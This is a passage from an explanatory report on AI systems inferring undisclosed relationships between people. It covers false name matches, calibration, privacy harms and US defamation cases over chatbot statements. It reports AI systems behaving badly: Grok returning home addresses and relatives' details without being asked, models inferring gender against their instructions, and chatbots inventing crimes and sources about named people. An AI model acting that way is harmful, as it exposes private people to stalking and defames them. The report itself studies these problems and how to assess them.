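People without a famous namesake are also at some risk of false links. When Wang and Song asked the models whether they recognised various names, GPT-5.6 Luna answered yes for 14.5% of the invented ones and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 19.9%. Some of those names may belong to real people, but the models had instructions not to guess.

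Models can also fill this gap with stereotypes. All three models in the study sometimes inferred a person's gender from the name alone, although they were supposed to use only the text. GPT-5.6 Luna did so about a third of the time. A model that makes this assumption might then infer that "their garden" belongs to a couple if the names suggest a man and a woman, but to friends if they suggest two women. The study didn't test relationships, but an assessor can do so by changing only the names, ages or genders in a text. If the model's answer changes from "couple" to "friends", it relied on an assumption about who forms couples.

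Wang and Song's simplest remedy was a one-sentence warning that the person might share a name with someone famous. It removed all the remembered occupations, ages and countries, but it also made GPT-5.6 Luna less likely to use evidence in the text. In texts that indicated gender, the model's accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. Running each text with and without the name, and using the nameless answer when the two differed, raised the model's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9% but doubled the number of queries.

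### One error on several pages

Three websites that call Dana and Milo a couple may all have copied one mistake. Suppose the odds that they are a couple are 1 to 100 before checking the sites, and a site is ten times as likely to call them a couple if it's true as if it's false. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10, to 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Three copies of one report would multiply them only by 10, to 1 to 10, or a 9% chance.

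Copies often share a misspelling, an odd phrase or an outdated job title. The assessor should look for the earliest version and find out how its author knew.

A second model's agreement isn't independent evidence if both models read the same misleading clue. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two models judged 372 pairs of similar researcher names. Both were at least 80% confident that seven of the pairs each referred to one person, and they were right about six. The seventh was two people with different given names who had worked with the same colleagues, which misled both models.

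### Calibration

Many systems assign a confidence to each link. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the links to which it assigns 80% confidence are true. To check this, an assessor needs links known to be true or false, grouped by the confidence the system assigned them.

One common measure is the calibration gap, which is the average confidence minus the share of correct answers. A positive gap means overconfidence. Another common measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true link and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. If a system states 100 links at 80% confidence and 60 are true, its calibration gap is 20 percentage points and its Brier score is 0.28. If it had stated 60% confidence for each link, the gap would be zero and the score would be 0.24.

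Current models differ widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). The best models scored 0.103, but five scored worse than random guessing would.

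Models with similar stated confidence can also differ greatly in accuracy. On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's study, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that good calibration isn't enough. A system that gives every link 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the links are true, but its figures don't help anyone tell the true links from the false ones. Conversely, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently too high but still useful for ranking their answers. An assessor could use such figures to decide which links to check first, but shouldn't read them as probabilities until someone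 has corrected them against known results.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a system is well calibrated on a test in which half the pairs are linked. An 80% confidence score then means the evidence has raised the odds of a link fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1. In a search where one pair in ten is linked, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to only 4:9, a 31% chance. A vendor's calibration figures are therefore of little use unless the reader knows the base rate of the test.

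### What to require before passing on a link

Sánchez argues that every claim should come with a "receipt", a record of the specific evidence that supports it. An assessor should ask for one at each step between Dana's pseudonymous account and the supposed romance. At least two sources that didn't copy each other should support the romance itself, because even extensive evidence that the account is Dana's doesn't show a romance.

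The report should also list the most plausible rival explanations and the evidence against each. If there is no evidence against "siblings", the system can report that Dana and Milo lent a garden to a charity, but not that they are a couple.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should act on an assumption only if the evidence establishes it, the user has confirmed it when asked, or the agent discloses the doubt while the action can still be undone. A manager can't unread an inferred link, so disclosing the doubt afterwards is little use. The manager's own belief that Dana and Milo are together can't confirm the link either. The evidence therefore has to establish it, and the standard of proof should be high because the claim could get someone fired or lead to a lawsuit.

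Finally, the system must be able to answer "cannot tell", and its operator must accept that it will then find fewer links. Given only the names, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 96% of Chen and Zhang's questions and answered the rest correctly. Qwen3-8B answered every question and got 67% right.

Giving a model the option to answer "cannot tell" doesn't ensure that it will do so when it should. Gemini 3.7 Flash declined 83% of the questions when it had only names. When Chen and Zhang gave it descriptions of other people, and told it that they described other people, it declined no more than 7% and was right about half the time. An assessor should therefore check that a system answers "cannot tell" both for pairs with plenty of irrelevant material and for pairs with hardly any.

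## Judging the harm when an inferred link is true

If Dana and Milo are a couple, one of them could still lose a job, a friendship or a safe address because a model accurately reported it. To judge how serious the harm is, an assessor needs to know how sensitive the link is, who learns of it, what that person can do with it, whether Dana or Milo could undo the damage, and whether they agree about disclosing it. These answers can be completely different for different recipients.

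| What to weigh | Dana's manager learns of the link | Dana's violent former partner learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Usually low, but high if Dana is a man who isn't out at work | High, because it leads to Dana's home |
| What the recipient can do | Gossip, or pass Dana over for promotion | Find Dana through Milo's address |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Hardly, since the manager can't unlearn it | Only if Dana moves again |
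| Whether their interests differ | Milo may not mind who knows | Milo has no reason of his own to hide his address |

An assessor shouldn't average these answers, because one serious answer can outweigh several mild ones. What the system added also matters. If Milo's public profile already names Dana as his partner, the manager could have found the link in a minute without the system. If the link can only be inferred by combining three scattered texts, the manager would probably never have found it alone.

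Some of these harms have happened to real people. Researchers or reporters have only shown that others are possible, and the rest are forecasts. Many of the documented cases involve older software or human investigators, so they are better evidence of what exposure does to people than of how often language models cause it.

### Friend suggestions that exposed clients and patients

Facebook's "People You May Know" friend suggestions exposed undisclosed links years before chatbots could. In Gizmodo's *How Facebook Outs Sex Workers*, Kashmir Hill described a sex worker who used a different name, email address and phone number for her work. Only her ordinary identity was on Facebook, but the site still suggested some of her regular clients as friends, so it might also have been showing them her real name.

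A pornography performer described more definite harm. Facebook recommended her private account, which was under her legal name, to her fans, and some of them began harassing her and trying to track down her family. She deleted the account.

In these cases, Facebook showed only a name and a photo, but the person who saw them already knew enough to recognize the relationship. A vague output can therefore expose a link, so an assessor should ask what the likely recipients know before treating such an output as harmless.

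The AI Incident Database's *Facebook People You May Know* entry lists a similar report from 2015, in which a psychiatrist said the feature was recommending her patients to one another. Sharing a psychiatrist is an affiliation link that reveals something about each patient's health.

Nobody outside Facebook could tell how it had made these connections. A spokesperson told Hill that the feature used more than 100 signals, but not a phone's location services or information from other companies' apps. The sex worker couldn't find out which signal had exposed her, so she couldn't stop it happening again. Facebook declined to offer an opt-out. It suggested a workaround, but admitted the day after the article appeared that the workaround didn't work.

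### Finding someone through relatives

A person in hiding can't make every relative hide too. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré reported a test of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Reporters at the technology site Futurism gave it the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, sometimes adding only the word "address". Grok immediately returned a correct current home address for ten of them and a former address for another seven. Without being asked, it often added accurate lists of family members and their addresses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused comparable requests.

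Grok probably didn't infer most of these relationships. Harrison Dupré suggests that it searched databases of personal records and compared the results with social media, workplace and school pages. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) dates the report to December 2025 and also treats data brokers as contributing to the problem. For someone trying to hide, though, it makes little difference whether a chatbot inferred the sister's address or copied it.

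OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classed the disclosures as realised harm because Grok had already given out private information. That is reasonable if disclosure is itself the harm. Futurism's test documents the disclosure and shows how stalking could begin, but the people asking were journalists, and they reported no case of a stalker using Grok to find somebody.

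### Sexual orientation and parentage

Some links reveal the same sensitive fact about both people. If Dana and Milo are both men, calling them a couple also discloses their sexual orientation, and Milo already being out doesn't protect Dana.

An affiliation can have the same effect. In 2012 The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had outed two University of Texas students to their fathers. The president of a queer chorus had added them to its Facebook group, and the site notified their friends. Facebook disclosed only their membership in the group, but their fathers inferred their sexual orientation from it.

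A child may have a strong claim to know who their biological parent is, even if that parent was promised anonymity. New Scientist reported in 2005 that a 15-year-old boy had traced the anonymous sperm donor his mother had used. A DNA database matched the boy with two men who shared a surname, which suggested that the donor had it too. His mother knew the donor's date and place of birth, so the boy bought a list of people born there on that day and found one with the surname.

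No single source named the sperm donor. The boy learned where he came from, the donor lost his anonymity, and neither could undo it. Other children conceived from the donor's sperm also had a stake in the result. Adoption can produce the same conflict when an adopted adult wants to find a birth parent who doesn't want contact. An assessor who asks only whether "the people concerned" would object will miss these conflicts between them.

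### Blackmail and impersonation

A blackmailer needs a true link that someone wants to hide from a particular audience. The Enron study showed that a model can find such a link, in this case an affair, but nobody in the study was blackmailed. A betrayed spouse might well want to know about an affair, even though the two people having it want it hidden.

Fraudsters who pose as a relative or manager already cause large losses. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Those working relationships were not secret. Inferred links could let fraudsters exploit less visible relationships, for example by giving them the name of a pensioner's grandson, but any estimate of how much fraud this would add is a forecast.

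Low precision does little to protect people from scams, because a fraudster can use a system that would be far too unreliable for an auditor. If a fraudster sends 10,000 messages in the names of supposed relatives and only 30% of the links are true, 3,000 people still receive a message that appears to come from a real relative.

### Penalties for association

Governments can penalise people for their personal ties or group memberships. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises a March 2025 Axios report on "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department initiative to revoke the visas of foreign students who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Officials planned to use AI to review the students' social media accounts.

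Three labour unions, the UAW, CWA and AFT, are suing over this and related monitoring. In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), they allege that the AI-assisted reviews cover the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. They also allege that members have stopped associating with the unions in public, given up leadership roles or stayed out of union elections, and that US citizens have kept quiet online to protect noncitizen relatives and friends. If they are right, people can be harmed by the fear that officials will infer a link, even before any official does so.

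The court hasn't yet decided whether these allegations are true. The U.S. government (2026) asked it to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the order the unions want would interfere with the administration of immigration law. The court refused in October 2026, according to *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia's (2026) report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which is suing on the unions' behalf.

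It is also unclear how much the government uses AI to infer links. The Intercept (2025) described the exact tools as a mystery. A judgement that a post supports Hamas is an inferred attribute, not a link between people. However, the unions quote a purchasing document in which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wrote that a vendor's tools could "link subjects" in ways that manual searches alone could not.

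A family link figured in the March 2025 detention of Badar Khan Suri, an Indian scholar at Georgetown University. The Department of Homeland Security accused him of spreading Hamas propaganda and being closely connected to a senior Hamas adviser. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge orders release of foreign researcher detained over Hamas praise*, the pro-Israel group Canary Mission identified the connection as Suri's father-in-law. According to the ACLU's *Suri v. Trump* summary, the detention appears to be based on his speech, his wife's similar speech and Palestinian origins, and her father's former employment in Gaza. Suri faces no criminal charge.

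In July 2026 an appeals court kept Suri free by two votes to one, The Jerusalem Post reported. The court ruled that immigration law didn't prevent a judge from ordering his release, but it didn't decide whether officials may penalise someone because of who their father-in-law is. There is no report that AI found the link, so the case is evidence only of what officials might do once they know about such a link.

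Other courts have ruled against related policies:

- In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston held that deporting noncitizen students and academics for pro-Palestinian advocacy violated the First Amendment, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which brought the case. It is on appeal, and the government filed its *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) on October 29.
- In August 2026 another federal judge found policies of deporting foreign students for their speech unconstitutional, as Spitalniak (2026), in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, reported.
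- In July 2026 a judge in Washington suspended a policy that penalised foreigners for work such as content moderation and fact-checking, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*. That policy attached the penalty to a professional affiliation.

The government also defeated a challenge to the rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025). The rule links named applicants to accounts that may not carry their names.

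### The case for inferring undisclosed links

Sometimes it is wrong to keep a relationship secret. An official who gives a contract to a spouse's company relies on nobody connecting the marriage record, the company register and the contract notice. People who hide assets often put them in the name of a relative or friend, so an investigator who couldn't infer relationships would rarely find the real owner. In the Panama Papers investigation, published in 2016, journalists worked through 11.5 million leaked files to connect offshore companies with politicians and their relatives and associates.

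Insurers have a similar reason to look for a link between two drivers who say they were strangers before they collided. Taxpayers, rival bidders and honest policyholders lose out when nobody finds such links, but they don't appear in the data. An assessment of harm should count their losses as well as the privacy of the people the system examines.

Genealogists and family-tracing services usually try to reunite or identify relatives, and often everyone involved is glad. Many of the people in a family tree are dead, though a living cousin may still be upset to learn of an affair. Someone separated from a brother by war has about as good a reason as anyone to infer a link, but Red Cross tracing services still ask the person they find before passing on an address. An AI system could likewise let the brother decide whether the searcher learns anything.

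A good purpose doesn't justify reporting every link the system finds. When an auditor looks for links between officials and company directors, some of the true ones will be affairs or ties between estranged siblings that have no bearing on any contract. The auditor should report only links that bear on a contract award.

### Whether combining public facts is a harm in itself

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the legal scholar Daniel Solove treats "aggregation" as a privacy problem in its own right. People disclose facts in separate places without expecting anyone to assemble them, and together the facts can reveal what none of them did alone. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a person's compiled criminal record even though the separate entries were often public in local courthouses.

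Under contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's objection would be to the setting the combined facts reach, rather than to how much they reveal.

The opposing view is that any wrong lies in what the recipient does with the inference, such as stalking Dana or denying Dana a promotion. Its supporters argue that reporters, historians and neighbours have always combined public facts. If anyone may read three pages and repeat what each contains, it's hard to explain why they may not say what the pages together imply, and a law against it would run into free-speech limits.

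When Dana's manager asks an agent about Dana out of curiosity, the answer is a harm on Solove's account because the manager now knows something that no single page disclosed. It is also a harm on Nissenbaum's account because the newsletter wasn't written for Dana's office. On the opposing view, no harm occurs until the manager misuses the information. But Dana may never learn why somebody else got the promotion, so a remedy for misuse could easily come too late or not at all.

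The comparison with ordinary reading also leaves out effort. A neighbour needed a reason to spend a weekend in the archives, whereas an agent can do the same search for every employee in a company. ICE's remark about manual searches suggests that its buyers were paying to avoid that effort.

The case of the official with the undisclosed spouse is harder for Solove's account to explain. The investigator combines public facts just as the manager's agent did, so aggregation alone can't explain why one inference seems objectionable and the other welcome. Solove doesn't claim that aggregation is always wrong, and would weigh it against other interests. The opposing view easily explains the case as ordinary reporting. Nissenbaum's view can explain it too, because the investigator reveals a marriage that the norms of public office require the official to declare.

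The two cases differ in whether there is a duty to disclose, so the assessor should ask whether either person owed this information to this recipient. Dana doesn't owe a merely curious manager any information about the relationship. If Dana starts approving Milo's invoices, the manager has a right to know that the two are partners, but not where they live or how long they have been together.

### Which inferences people accept

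Nissenbaum's approach depends on norms, so it helps to know what people find acceptable. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied this with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool that extracted facts from their messages and then used a language model to draw conclusions the participants hadn't stated. The tool sorted these conclusions into six categories, including relationships.

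For each category, each participant chose one inference, and the tool added the remaining one it had rated most sensitive. This produced 215 inferences, because one participant had only one inference about relationships. Participants rated each inference on several five-point scales and then discussed their ratings in interviews.

Most of the 18 participants weren't alarmed by the inferences. Average comfort was 3.97 out of 5, and participants reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of those weren't useful for the system to know.

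Participants were much less comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising (average comfort 1.74) than with those they found intrusive but unsurprising (3.17). An undisclosed link that a system has inferred from scattered remarks seems likely to surprise people, although the study didn't test that directly.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with different parties using each inference.

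| Who would use the inference | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools, to take actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Relationship inferences were the least welcome, and people objected more to outside recipients than to the platform. These results support judging a link by both its content and who receives it. But the study paired each recipient with only one use, so it can't separate the effect of the recipient from that of the purpose. People might have objected less to advertisers receiving the information for a different purpose.

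The sample was small, fairly young and unusually familiar with AI, and the relationship scores are based on only 35 inferences. The tool approximated what a chatbot might infer, so ChatGPT itself may not draw or keep the same conclusions. None of the recipients was an employer, a relative or a former partner, though an undisclosed link often does the most harm when one of these people learns of it.

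Monteiro and colleagues asked only the person whose chats they were, which is the biggest gap when it comes to links. A participant could be comfortable with an inference about their marriage that their spouse would hate. A study of links would need to recruit both people, show each the same inference separately, and record how often they disagreed about who should see it.

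## Judging whether a false link is defamatory

Someone can lose a job or a marriage because of a false link. The usual legal remedy is a claim for defamation, a false statement that harms someone's reputation. Truth is a defence in most countries, so an accurate report that Dana and Milo are a couple is normally a matter for privacy law, however much harm it does.

The requirements for defamation differ between countries and between US states. Adams (2026), a Delaware judge, listed five for that state in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The statement must be defamatory in character, reach a third party and refer to the claimant. The third party must understand its defamatory character, and the claimant must suffer injury. Under US law the claimant must usually also show that the statement was one of fact, that it was false, and that the publisher was at fault.

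The claimant in that case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, alleges that Google's AI products invented crimes and accusations about him. Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether the claimant could win by proving them, so Adams did not decide whether Google defamed anyone.

Few courts have gone further than this in cases about AI statements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine such US lawsuits by June 2026. No US court had awarded damages over a chatbot's statement by October 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025).

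### Hedges and warnings

"Dana and Milo are married" is a statement of fact because anyone with access to the marriage register can check it, while "Dana and Milo would make a lovely couple" is an opinion that nobody can prove false.

"Dana and Milo may be a couple" is harder to classify. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that words such as "in my opinion" don't protect a statement that implies a false fact. It took a similar view of hedging in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case under credit-reporting law. The credit agency had flagged people as potential matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers because they shared a first and last name with someone on it. The court thought the label "potential terrorist" did much the same kind of harm as "terrorist".

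Showing the evidence for an inferred link reduces the legal risk more than adding "may". US courts generally protect a conclusion if the reader can see the facts behind it, and those facts are accurate and complete. "The charity's newsletter thanked Dana and Milo for the use of their garden, so they may be a couple" is therefore safer than "they may be a couple", because the reader can see how weak the evidence is. The protection could fail if the system left out a line about Dana's husband or made up the newsletter. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI fabricated sources for its claims about him.

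Most providers rely instead on a general warning that the system makes mistakes. Such a warning helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case about the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist, Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent reasons for the ruling, one of which was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact.

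But Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and was using a version whose information ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. Dana's manager would probably have no such clues, and a claim that two people are a couple isn't odd enough to make most readers suspicious.

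AEI argues that the ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. Goldman points out that if warnings were enough on their own, such lawsuits would be pointless. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), two practising lawyers advise companies that warnings alone are not enough.

Google is now making the argument in *Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing over false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company argued in January that its warnings would stop ordinary users from believing that the summaries conveyed facts. The judge let part of the case proceed in September because the two sides disputed whether a warning had appeared at all. Adams also put off considering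 Google's warnings because she couldn't tell which ones people reading about Starbuck had seen.

An assessor should give little weight to a general warning. A note attached to the link itself, such as "no source states how these two people know each other", is much more likely to change what a reader believes.

### Who the statement is about

A statement can refer to someone without naming them. If a system reports that "the owner of this account" is having an affair, the statement refers to Dana for any reader who knows the account is Dana's.

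A false link can defame either of the people it connects, and sometimes a third person. In *Cassidy v. Daily Mirror* (1929), an English newspaper had printed a photograph of a man and a woman and announced their engagement. The man was already married. His wife, whom the newspaper hadn't mentioned, argued that her acquaintances would conclude she had been living with him unmarried, and she won. If a system reports that Milo is engaged to Dana, Milo's wife could make a similar argument. The assessor should check whether an inferred link contradicts anyone else's relationship.

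### How false the link has to be

Courts generally ignore small errors if the substance of a statement is true. If Dana and Milo have been together for two years, a report that they have been together for three isn't defamatory.

A link can be substantially true about one person and false about the other. Suppose a system reports that Dana is having an affair with Milo, when the affair is actually with Piotr. Dana may have no claim, because the damaging part is true, but Milo may have a good one, because he had no part in the affair.

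Summaries can also exaggerate. A system might, for example, turn "the police interviewed Dana and Milo" into "Dana and Milo are suspected accomplices". The two lawsuits that brought The Volokh Conspiracy's count to nine allege that AI summaries overstated accusations in published documents. Courts have long handled such claims against newspapers.

In US cases about matters of public concern, the claimant normally has to prove that the statement is false. A register can show that Dana isn't married to Milo, but no similar record shows that they aren't having an affair, so Dana might have to hand over private messages to prove it.

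### When an association harms a reputation

Whether a false link is defamatory depends on whether it attributes bad conduct or discreditable choices to somebody. Many false links are not defamatory. For example, nobody would think less of two people because they were wrongly described as cousins.

| False statement | Likely effect on Dana's reputation |
|---|---|
| Dana is Milo's cousin | None, if there is nothing discreditable about Milo |
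| Dana and Milo are a couple, and both are single | Usually none, unless a duty forbids it, as between a therapist and a patient |
| Dana and Milo are a couple, and Milo is married | Harmful, because it implies an affair |
| Dana is the sibling of a convicted murderer | Usually none in law, because it attributes no conduct to Dana |
| Dana helped a sibling hide stolen money | Harmful, because it accuses Dana of a crime |
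| Dana belongs to a violent extremist group | Harmful, because membership implies support |

A false claim that someone is related to a criminal can do real damage without being defamatory. In *Rose v. Daily Mirror* (1940), New York's highest court rejected a claim by a family whom a newspaper had wrongly identified as the widow and children of a self-confessed murderer. This treatment may seem harsh, since a landlord might refuse a flat to a murderer's sibling.

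What counts as defamatory also changes with social attitudes. A New York appeals court held in 2012 that falsely calling someone gay is no longer inherently defamatory, so a false report that two single men are a couple may not be either.

In December 2023 Starbuck, who is now suing Google for defamation, learned that Bard, an early Google chatbot, was incorrectly linking him to someone his complaint calls a "notorious white supremacist". Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) identifies that person as Richard Spencer and suggests that Google could be liable for the link, but the link isn't among the 22 statements Starbuck is suing over, which all date from August to October 2025. It matters only as evidence that Google knew its products were making false statements about him.

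### True facts that imply a false link

A system can imply a false link without stating it. For example, it might write, "Dana and Milo left the party together at midnight. Milo's wife was abroad that week." Both sentences could be true, but many readers would infer an affair. Lawyers call this defamation by implication.

In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), a newspaper had reported that a woman went to another woman's home, found her own husband there with the other woman, and shot the other woman. The report didn't mention that the wounded woman's husband and some neighbours were also in the room. Tennessee's Supreme Court held that the newspaper couldn't defend itself by showing that each detail was accurate, because the report had falsely implied an affair.

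Florida's Supreme Court has said that a publisher can defame someone by implication either by placing facts side by side so that they suggest a defamatory connection, or by leaving out facts that would remove the suggestion. A model that gathers scattered remarks about two people could easily do both.

A single word can falsely link two people. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes how Microsoft's Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The summary described the educator's career, then continued with "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Each half was true of one of the men, but "however" implied that they were the same person.

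Some US courts also require the wording to suggest that the publisher intended or endorsed the implication. They developed that rule for human writers. With a model, a court might look at the whole answer or at the operator's instructions. An instruction to "identify possible affairs" would make it hard to argue that the implication was unintended.

### False light

Many US states also recognise a privacy claim called false light. The claimant must show that the defendant publicised something false about them, that a reasonable person would find it highly offensive, and that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

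False light doesn't require damage to reputation, so it could cover some links that defamation doesn't. For example, a website might falsely and repeatedly present Dana as a murderer's child. Readers might not think less of Dana, but the claim could still be highly offensive.

Most chatbot answers don't reach enough people to support a false light claim. The statement usually has to reach the public, or so many people that it is sure to become public knowledge. An answer that only Dana's manager sees wouldn't qualify, though it would meet defamation's requirement that one other person receive the statement. Several states, including Florida, Texas and Minnesota, have also rejected false light as a separate claim.

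### Publication to someone else

In defamation law, a statement is published when a third party receives it. If Dana asks a chatbot about herself and gets a false answer, the answer is not published unless someone else also gets a false answer. A false link in a database that nobody has read is also unpublished.

In *TransUnion*, the agency had wrongly flagged all 8,185 people covered by the claim, but it had sent reports about only 1,853 of them to outside businesses during the period in question. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 couldn't sue for damages over the flag in federal court.

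Starbuck faces the same problem on a larger scale. He alleges that his children, his colleagues and two people who approached him received false statements. He also relies on an answer from Google's AI which said that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he couldn't call its AI unreliable and then rely on its output. Adams allowed the allegation for now because it was possible that the figure was right. She added that Starbuck might find it difficult to prove publication later.

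A chatbot's figure about other users' conversations is poor evidence, because it can usually produce a precise number without access to any record of them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) called such "admissions" red herrings that don't show what the facts are. An assessor should look for server logs, dated screenshots and witnesses who saw the answer themselves.

### Fault and what a complaint changes

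US law makes it much harder for public figures to win defamation cases. They must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. At trial, they must prove it with clear and convincing evidence. A private individual usually has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

Dana and Milo are private figures, and a little press coverage wouldn't necessarily change that. In *Time v. Firestone* (1976), a magazine wrongly reported that a court granted a wealthy man a divorce because of his wife's adultery. The US Supreme Court treated the wife as a private figure, although newspapers had followed the divorce closely. Other people are public figures only on particular subjects, and the courts put Walters and Keene in this group.

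Even negligence can be hard to prove. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would make things up. The judge replied that this would make the company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. Goldman worries that such reasoning lets the biggest companies set the standard for everyone.

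The tests in earlier sections could provide the kind of evidence Walters lacked. If comparable systems can answer "cannot tell", but a provider removed that option to make its product seem more useful, that provider has been less careful than its competitors.

They might even help to show actual malice. The Walters court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer would "probably be false". Someone who had measured the precision of the hypothetical search through every pair of employees would know that more than 99% of the couples it reported were false, so continuing to present them as couples would look reckless. That argument hasn't been tested in court, and it wouldn't work against a general chatbot whose answers are usually right.

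A specific complaint gives a provider a reason to doubt a particular statement. Starbuck complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and sent two letters that reached Google's legal department on or after July 31 and August 12, 2025. All the statements in the claim came after the letters. Google argued that Starbuck's legal complaint didn't say what was in the letters and that lawyers weren't responsible for its AI. Adams left both points for later, but Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people responsible for the statements acted with actual malice.

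Keene similarly alleges that he complained several times from May 2025, that Google privately apologised for an error by its AI, and that false statements continued into late September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Google hadn't responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in mid-October.

A complaint about one false link won't necessarily show that a provider knew about another. If Dana complains that a system falsely said she was married to Milo, and the system later invents an affair with Piotr, the provider can say it had no warning of the second claim. A useful complaint gives the question, the exact answer, the date and the reason the link is false. Sending it to the address the provider uses for legal complaints makes it harder for the provider to deny having seen it.

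### Proving damage

Dana would need to show what harm the false link caused. A dismissal letter that mentions the supposed affair would be strong evidence, but losing a promotion to someone else would prove very little.

US states differ on whether a court can presume damage. Delaware allows this for some especially serious kinds of statement. Tennessee never does, but it accepts proof of humiliation or emotional distress as well as financial loss. Adams didn't have to choose between the two states' laws, because Starbuck had described fears of an attack on his family and had received death threats. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage. The ABA Journal reported that he also couldn't obtain punitive damages because he hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

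Businesses can often produce better evidence of harm because they can count cancelled orders, whereas Dana may never learn why a friend stopped calling. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is suing Google over AI answers in which potential customers read false claims that it was in legal trouble. The Daily Upside (2025) considered its damages much easier to prove than those in the better-known cases.

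### Developer, deployer or user

Responsibility for a false link could fall on the model's developer, the business that offers the model to users (the deployer), and the user who passes the answer on. The lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government advise developers and deployers to prepare for courts to treat them as publishers. But a deployer that tells a general-purpose model to find romances among employees has chosen the task, the data and the audience, so it will often be easier to blame than the developer.

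Users take on their own liability when they repeat a claim. If Dana's manager tells the office that Dana and Milo are having an affair, it is generally no defence that the claim came from a chatbot. The manager may have been negligent not to check. The law protects some workplace communications, such as a report to someone who needs the information to investigate misconduct, but it does not protect gossip.

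In the United States, AI companies might also try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It doesn't protect a service from liability for content that the service helped to create.

On that distinction, a search engine that displays the charity's newsletter has a strong defence. A model that turns "their garden" into "Dana and Milo are a couple" has added the false link itself, so its provider's defence is weak. The provider's position is less clear if the model copies "possible relative: Milo" from a people-search site, because the false link came from someone else.

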